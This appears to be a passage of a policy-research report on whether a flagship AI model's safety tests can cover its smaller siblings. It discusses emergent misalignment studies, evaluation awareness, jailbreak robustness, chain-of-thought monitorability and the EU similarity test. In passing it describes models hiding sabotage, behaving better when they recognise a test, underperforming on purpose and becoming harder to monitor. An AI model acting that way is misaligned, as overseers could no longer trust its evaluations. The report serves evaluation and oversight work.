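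The sibling's 2% figure is the better estimate of how often the current model, with these tools, would do the forbidden thing. The 20% figure indicates how often it could do so if a user supplied better tools or the developer's next update made it more capable, assuming it would be equally inclined to misbehave in the runs where it now lacks the skill. Evaluators can estimate *c* by giving the model permission to take the same steps and counting how often it succeeds. Without a control like this, nobody can tell how much of the gap in hidden sabotage between Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reflects skill.

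### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Customers fine-tune the smaller siblings too, and a developer might hope to predict the effects by fine-tuning only the flagship.

The evidence that larger models are more susceptible comes mainly from Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then took 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters and fine-tuned two versions of each on insecure code and two on secure code, using different random seeds. The models completed 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the completions from 0 to 10. The measure of emergent misalignment is the difference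 in grade between the insecure and secure versions.

When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned models on insecure code, size and susceptibility had a correlation of 0.67. Among the open models, only Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. Llama-3.1-70B showed it only once, and the smallest Qwen and Llama models hardly showed it at all. The effect was reversed in gpt-oss-20b, where the version trained on insecure code got the better grades. The correlation rose to 0.90 when they fine-tuned on reckless medical advice instead.

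With only 13 models, a correlation of 0.67 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9, and the models above 200 billion parameters account for most of it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on 13 fine-tuning datasets and found no clear relationship with size. They scored eight kinds of misbehaviour, from deception to flattery, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. For each kind, they computed

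(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A result of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves every time. The table gives the averages for the two pairs of siblings from the same generation, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Average shift | Ability | Coherent answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 | +3.8 |
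| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 | +2.5 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 | −2.8 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 | −1.6 |

The Gemma models are equally susceptible overall, and the smaller Qwen model is slightly more susceptible than the larger one. Despite the tie, the larger Gemma model shifted more toward flattering its users (0.116, compared with 0.005 for the smaller one), while the smaller one shifted more toward stating falsehoods (0.271, compared with 0.200).

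The other columns show why such comparisons are difficult. The small Gemma model lost ability, so some of its new falsehoods may be mistakes. The small Qwen model lost twice as many coherent answers as the large one, and Domingues and colleagues score only coherent answers, so its results come from a smaller and possibly unrepresentative set. For four of the eight behaviours, including dangerous content, a refusal counts as a safe answer, so if fine-tuning makes a model more inclined to refuse, it will look better on these four whether or not its other tendencies have changed.

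The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because Domingues and colleagues tested nothing above 70 billion parameters. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier experiment with medical data that reverses the table's order for the Qwen3 pair. In that experiment, about 42% of Qwen3-32B's answers were misaligned, compared with no more than 9% of Qwen3-8B's. A developer could not have used either experiment to predict which sibling would do worse in the other.

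Differences in training might explain much of this. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment usually appears late in fine-tuning, after the model has learned the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill by step 8 of 40 but showed no significant misalignment. Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default removed about three quarters of its misalignment and preserved almost all of the skill. Two siblings trained for the same number of steps may be at different points in this process, and the resulting gap in misalignment would look like an effect of size.

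The format of the data also matters. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, and the misalignment rate fell by an average of 52.5%. They also found that fine-tuned models misbehaved most on prompts that the original model represented internally as similar to the training data. Two siblings may represent the same prompts differently, so using only one dataset and one set of questions can favour one of them.

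### Evaluation awareness

Comparing models' tendencies is only fair if the models recognise the test about equally often. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) studied models of 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reported that awareness follows a power law, growing in proportion to a fixed power of the model's size. They measured awareness with linear probes. To build each probe, they ran pairs of test-like and ordinary prompts through a model and took the average difference in its internal activity at one layer. They then used that difference to sort 400 other prompts into tests and real use. The probe's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random real-use prompt, so 0.5 is guessing.

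The evidence for the law within families is thin. Gemma 3 was the only family with more than two sizes, and its largest model did not fit the pattern. Awareness also did not increase with size in the Qwen models. Chaudhary and colleagues excluded them from the main analysis because of anomalous results, which they suspected came from earlier exposure to test data.

In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) repeated the method with more model sizes per family and found no sign that Qwen had memorised this test. He also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test.

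| Family | Parameters (billions) | Probe score | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.586 | 50.7% |

The order was irregular in Qwen 2.5 and reversed in Gemma 2, where the smallest model was the most aware on both measures. The smallest Llama 3.2 model had the highest probe score of all, 0.873, but when asked, it was right only about half the time and gave a usable answer to 60% of the questions. This is another example of the competence problem, since a model that cannot follow the answer format will seem unaware.

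Both studies also report the score from each model's best layer, chosen using the same 400 prompts that produced the score. Larger models usually have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck, which would slightly exaggerate any increase in score with model size. It still seems safe to conclude that small siblings can also represent the difference between tests and real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a usable internal distinction between the two in all six models it examined, including the smaller and larger members of the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families.

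A model that recognises more tests than its sibling can score better even if it misbehaves more often. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If its true rate of misbehaviour is *m* and it recognises a share *a* of the tests, its observed rate is *m*(1 − *a*). A flagship that misbehaves 10% of the time and recognises 60% of the tests would score 4%. A sibling that misbehaves 6% of the time and recognises 20% would score 4.8%, so it would look worse than the flagship despite misbehaving less.

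However, real models do not always behave better in tests. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) presented harmful requests either as part of an evaluation or as real use. Four of the models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, refused 7 to 20 percentage points less often when the request looked like an evaluation. Olmo 3 refused more often. So even a developer that knows its flagship is more aware of being tested than the sibling doesn't know whether to correct the scores up or down.

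### Jailbreak resistance

The pattern is clearer for jailbreaks, at least among models with safety training. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, attacked two families of open models with automated methods that append a short string of tokens to the prompt. Most of their models were classifiers without safety training, and their results were irregular. When the task was to judge film reviews, the attack succeeded against the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spam detection, the attack succeeded more often as the models grew from 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters.

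Qwen2.5-Instruct, which had safety training, was the exception. Each larger model, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, was harder to jailbreak. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from each safety example, as they did when trained as classifiers on attacked prompts. If the same holds for chat models, a small sibling that receives the same safety data as its flagship will probably be less robust.

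Howe and colleagues attack a model only on items it handled correctly beforehand, so that they don't mistake a lack of ability for vulnerability to attack. For harmful requests, those are the ones it refused. This isolates robustness, but it makes small models look safer than they are because it excludes the harmful requests they answer without any attack. The smallest Qwen model refused only about 56% of harmful requests before any attack, compared with 98% for the largest. A developer deciding whether to release a sibling needs to count the requests it answers without an attack as well.

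Later studies mostly find that smaller models are easier to jailbreak. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) found a large gap between small and large models. When it recounted every incoherent reply as a failed attack, attacks still succeeded on average about 40% of the time against the small models (excluding Phi) and about 16% against the large ones, although the ranking of the small models changed. The larger models were also newer or better aligned, so size may not fully explain the gap.

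*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) avoids much of this problem by comparing models of three sizes that share a data recipe. The average jailbreak success rate fell from 78% at 150 million parameters to 70% at 300 million and 49% at 1 billion, though all these models are tiny by commercial standards. Models with a common ancestor were vulnerable to nearly the same jailbreak prompts, with a correlation of about 0.98, while models that shared only a recipe were less alike. A sibling trained separately could therefore fail on different prompts from its flagship even if the two had the same jailbreak success rate.

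Two models with the same jailbreak rate may not be equally dangerous, because jailbreaking can reduce one model's capabilities more than another's. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance when jailbroken, compared with 7.7% for Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort.

GPT-5.6 Terra resisted known prompt injections better than the larger Sol, so even a trend that consistently rises or falls with model size among research models is a poor substitute for testing a particular sibling.

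### Readable reasoning

Size also seems to affect monitorability. OpenAI found that larger models in two open model families had somewhat better control over their written reasoning, though the trend levelled off at larger sizes. Longer reasoning reduced this control. Comparing a flagship at low effort with a sibling at high effort would therefore mix the effects of size and effort.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) adds that models that predict text better can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Large models generally predict text better than small ones, so a small sibling that reasons at length to match its flagship on a task should be easier to monitor, because it has to write more down and has less control over what it writes. If so, the flagship's results would understate how easily the sibling can be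 monitored. However, OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, and confirming the inference would require testing monitors directly on both models.

Distillation may make a small model harder to monitor than its size suggests. OpenAI found that training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning, and a distilled sibling is trained on its flagship's answers. A sibling released months after its flagship may also be harder to monitor because it is newer. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the systems AISI tests before release.

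## What legal rules require before one model's tests may cover another

European rules let developers rely on one model's assessment when they release another, even though research on model size has produced no reliable formula for converting a flagship's results into a sibling's. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, large-scale harms that arise from those models' abilities. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to comply.

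Signing the code is voluntary. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had signed by August 2025, but Meta had not (Campos, 2025, *The EU Code of Practice*). Developers that don't sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify and analyse the model's systemic risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and add safeguards if they are not. Every assessment must cover CBRN weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The signatory describes all this in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

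### The similarity test

A signatory can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". It makes the comparison separately for each risk, so a sibling may qualify for CBRN weapons but not for loss of control. The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It has been through the full assessment, the developer found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. Models already on the market when the code came out in July 2025 don't need this.
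2. The developer knows enough about its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The code assumes this for a developer's own models.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must meet three more:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The benchmarks must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard small gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
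3. The developer knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities, safeguards or access to tools that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reason to expect such an increase.

The developer must leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information, and justify its conclusion in the Model Report.

The test does not mention distillation or model families. The reference model does not have to be the flagship or the new model's teacher, so a developer that trained a sibling from scratch can use the test too.

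Unlike the ceiling argument, this test can work even when the flagship has crossed a capability threshold, because safeguards may have made the flagship's risks acceptable. The sibling then needs adequate safeguards too. Campos gives the example of a developer that shows Claude Opus is safe and applies similar protections to Sonnet and Haiku. GPT-5.6 Luna lacks some of the classifiers that protect Sol, so under this test OpenAI would have to argue that Luna is weak enough not to need them.

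The code names four duties that fall away for a similarly safe model.

| Duty | When it falls away |
|---|---|
| Evaluation by independent outsiders before release | The model passes the test for the risk in question |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | The model passes the test for the risk in question |
| Updating the Model Report every six months, which applies to a developer's most capable models | The model passes for every risk the developer identified |
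| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | The model counts as similarly safe or safer |

The developer must still identify the sibling's risks, justify its release to the AI Office, monitor it in use and report serious incidents. The developer may cover several models in one report and need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. A serious incident involving the reference model can also require the developer to update the sibling's report. If the reference model no longer qualifies as one, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

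The code also seems to prevent developers from comparing each new model only with the one before it. A recent model can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, and a model that skipped outside evaluation probably has not. This test would therefore make it harder to repeat OpenAI's reasoning about the August version of Luna, which it compared with the July version.

### Earlier drafts and enforcement

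The drafters originally gave more weight to a model's origin. Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2025), in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, told developers to take "safe originator models" into account when analysing risk, and exempted "sufficiently safe" models from outside assessment before release. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a sample policy based mainly on that draft, lets a developer skip some or all of the assessment for a model made by minor modifications to one it has already assessed, if the original reasons for accepting the risk clearly still apply. It gives "safely derived models" as an example. Hugging Face, in *EU AI Act*, welcomed the draft's attempt to avoid duplicated work on derived models.

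Training a small student from random weights is hardly a minor modification of its teacher, so a distilled sibling might not have counted as safely derived. METR's sample also exempts models "similar to other safe models" from outside assessment. The final code kept only this kind of comparison between similar models.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office had until then relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office expected to continue these discussions and to use its formal powers where discussion proved insufficient. The guidance CADE describes covers modified models, compute thresholds and incident reports, but CADE mentions no change to the similarity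 test. Private discussions leave less of a public record than formal decisions, so outsiders may not learn how large a "negligible" margin can be.

### Applying the test to a distilled sibling

Suppose a developer distils a small sibling from its flagship and then gives the sibling separate safety training. The sibling scores below the flagship on every general benchmark. The flagship has been through the full assessment, and the AI Office has the report.

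The flagship qualifies as the reference model without any new tests of the sibling, unless the developer has reasonable grounds to think the flagship's risks have become unacceptable since its release. The developer may have such grounds if, for example, users have found a jailbreak that defeats the flagship's weapons safeguards.

The developer must next consider whether the sibling could cause harm in materially different ways. The code lists scalability, the number of users and the release strategy among the sources of risk. The developer can start from the flagship's risk scenarios but has to check whether they still fit, given the sibling's lower price and form of release.

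The benchmarks must be relevant to each risk, so the sibling's general scores don't satisfy the benchmark condition. The developer needs scores for both models on tests of biology, hacking and manipulation, and of abilities that could contribute to loss of control, such as evading oversight. It should run these tests on versions that refuse as little as possible.

Requiring the sibling to score no higher than the flagship on *any* benchmark is strict when the two models are close in ability. If the sibling has a 10% chance of beating the flagship on each benchmark through noise, and the results are independent, its chance of meeting the condition on all *k* benchmarks is 0.9^*k*, or 59% for five benchmarks and 12% for twenty. The exception for minor gains makes the condition more workable but leaves more to the developer's judgement. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored higher than its reference,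 Sonnet 4, on two of the seven capability tests described earlier. A developer could also make the condition easier to meet by running fewer benchmarks.

The condition makes little sense for propensity tests, where a lower score may be worse. If a test measures how often a model tells the truth, a sibling that lies more than the flagship would pass with its lower score. The drafters evidently had capability tests in mind, so the final condition has to cover propensities and safeguards.

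Separate safety training is a known difference, but it disqualifies the sibling from relying on the flagship's tests only if the developer could foresee a material increase in risk. Budathoki and colleagues found that distillation can weaken refusals, so the developer needs to measure the sibling's refusals and its resistance to jailbreaks. For loss of control, it also needs to test for deception, sabotage and overstepping instructions. A developer that runs none of these tests might argue that it *knows* of no difference. The code requires a safety margin for missing information, which counts against that argument, but it does not specify how large the margin must be.

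The flagship's tests could then plausibly cover the sibling for CBRN weapons and cyber attack risks if the sibling proved weaker on the relevant tests and about as hard to jailbreak. They could cover it for loss of control only if its tendencies were no more dangerous than the flagship's, and its lower general scores do not help establish that.

### Siblings below the compute threshold

Some siblings don't need to pass this test, because the code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers may leave the computation used to train a teacher out of this total, but must include the computation used to generate private synthetic data, even data they later discard.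 If a model starts from existing weights, the computation used to train those weights counts too.

These rules treat different kinds of sibling very differently. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and running a model takes about two. Suppose the flagship has 1 trillion parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

6 · 10¹² · 3·10¹³ = 1.8·10²⁶ operations

A sibling with 30 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens needs 5.4·10²⁴ floating-point operations, but the total that counts for it depends on how the developer uses the flagship.

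| Method | Operations that count | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch without a teacher | 5.4·10²⁴ | No |
| The same, then fine-tuning on answers selected from 500 billion tokens written by the flagship | 6.4·10²⁴ | No |
| Matching the flagship's probabilities on all 30 trillion tokens | 6.5·10²⁵ | Probably |
| Pruning the flagship | At least 1.8·10²⁶ | Yes |

The second sibling falls below the threshold, even though its teacher is at eighteen times the threshold. The third is probably above it, because running the flagship over the whole training set takes 6·10²⁵ operations. The guidelines don't specify whether this computation counts when the text isn't synthetic, but their general rule is to include all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities.

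The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. Campos reports that the code's chairs have publicly suggested raising the threshold to 10²⁶, which would leave only the pruned sibling above it.

The rules are looser for outsiders who modify a flagship. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says they take on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as training the original model did.

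### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The law as signed does not mention distillation or require developers to add a teacher's training compute to the student's. In the example, the first three siblings would fall below the threshold. The pruned one would probably exceed it because it is a modified version of the flagship.

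SB 53 has no equivalent of the European similarity test. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators, and its published framework must explain how it decides whether a modification is substantial. The law doesn't prescribe particular tests, so a developer could apparently report an assessment that relies partly on a larger model's results, provided it describes the assessment honestly.

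The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a cost above $5 million. It defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities.

The second sibling in the table would probably have met the cost condition, since training it costs about $7.5 million if a chip performs 4·10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. But a developer could have argued that a much weaker sibling lacks capabilities similar to the flagship's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments to bring it closer to California's law. The distillation clause is from the June text, so whether New York still covers such a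 sibling depends on whether the amendments kept the clause.

### The cost of testing every sibling

One argument for an exemption is that separate tests take time. Samwald and colleagues suggest that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. OpenAI released six models of the GPT-6 family in about 54 business days between September and November 2026. Testing them one after another for a single risk would take at least 120 business days, and testing them in parallel would require more staff and computing power. Outside evaluators are also in short supply, and the European Commission acknowledges that their field is still developing. If they spend a month testing a very weak sibling, they have less time to test the next flagship.

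The objection is that the exemption removes outside evaluators based on the developer's own comparison. Google's tests of Gemini 3.7 Flash suggest that lightweight benchmarks can miss what experts get out of a model. A model that recognises the tests might also underperform on purpose. The developer need not publish a summary of the sibling's Model Report, so researchers outside the AI Office may be unable to check the comparison.

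Skipping a sibling's tests is easiest to justify for expensive capability tests, such as expert red-teaming and hacking trials that last for days, when the sibling is clearly weaker in the relevant field. It is harder to justify for tests of refusals and tendencies, which a larger model's results predict poorly. Many of those tests are automated and fairly cheap, though OpenAI's 700,000-hour jailbreak search was not cheap. The code doesn't distinguish between these kinds of tests. Once a sibling passes the comparison for a given risk, the developer can skip outside tests of both its capabilities and its safeguards.
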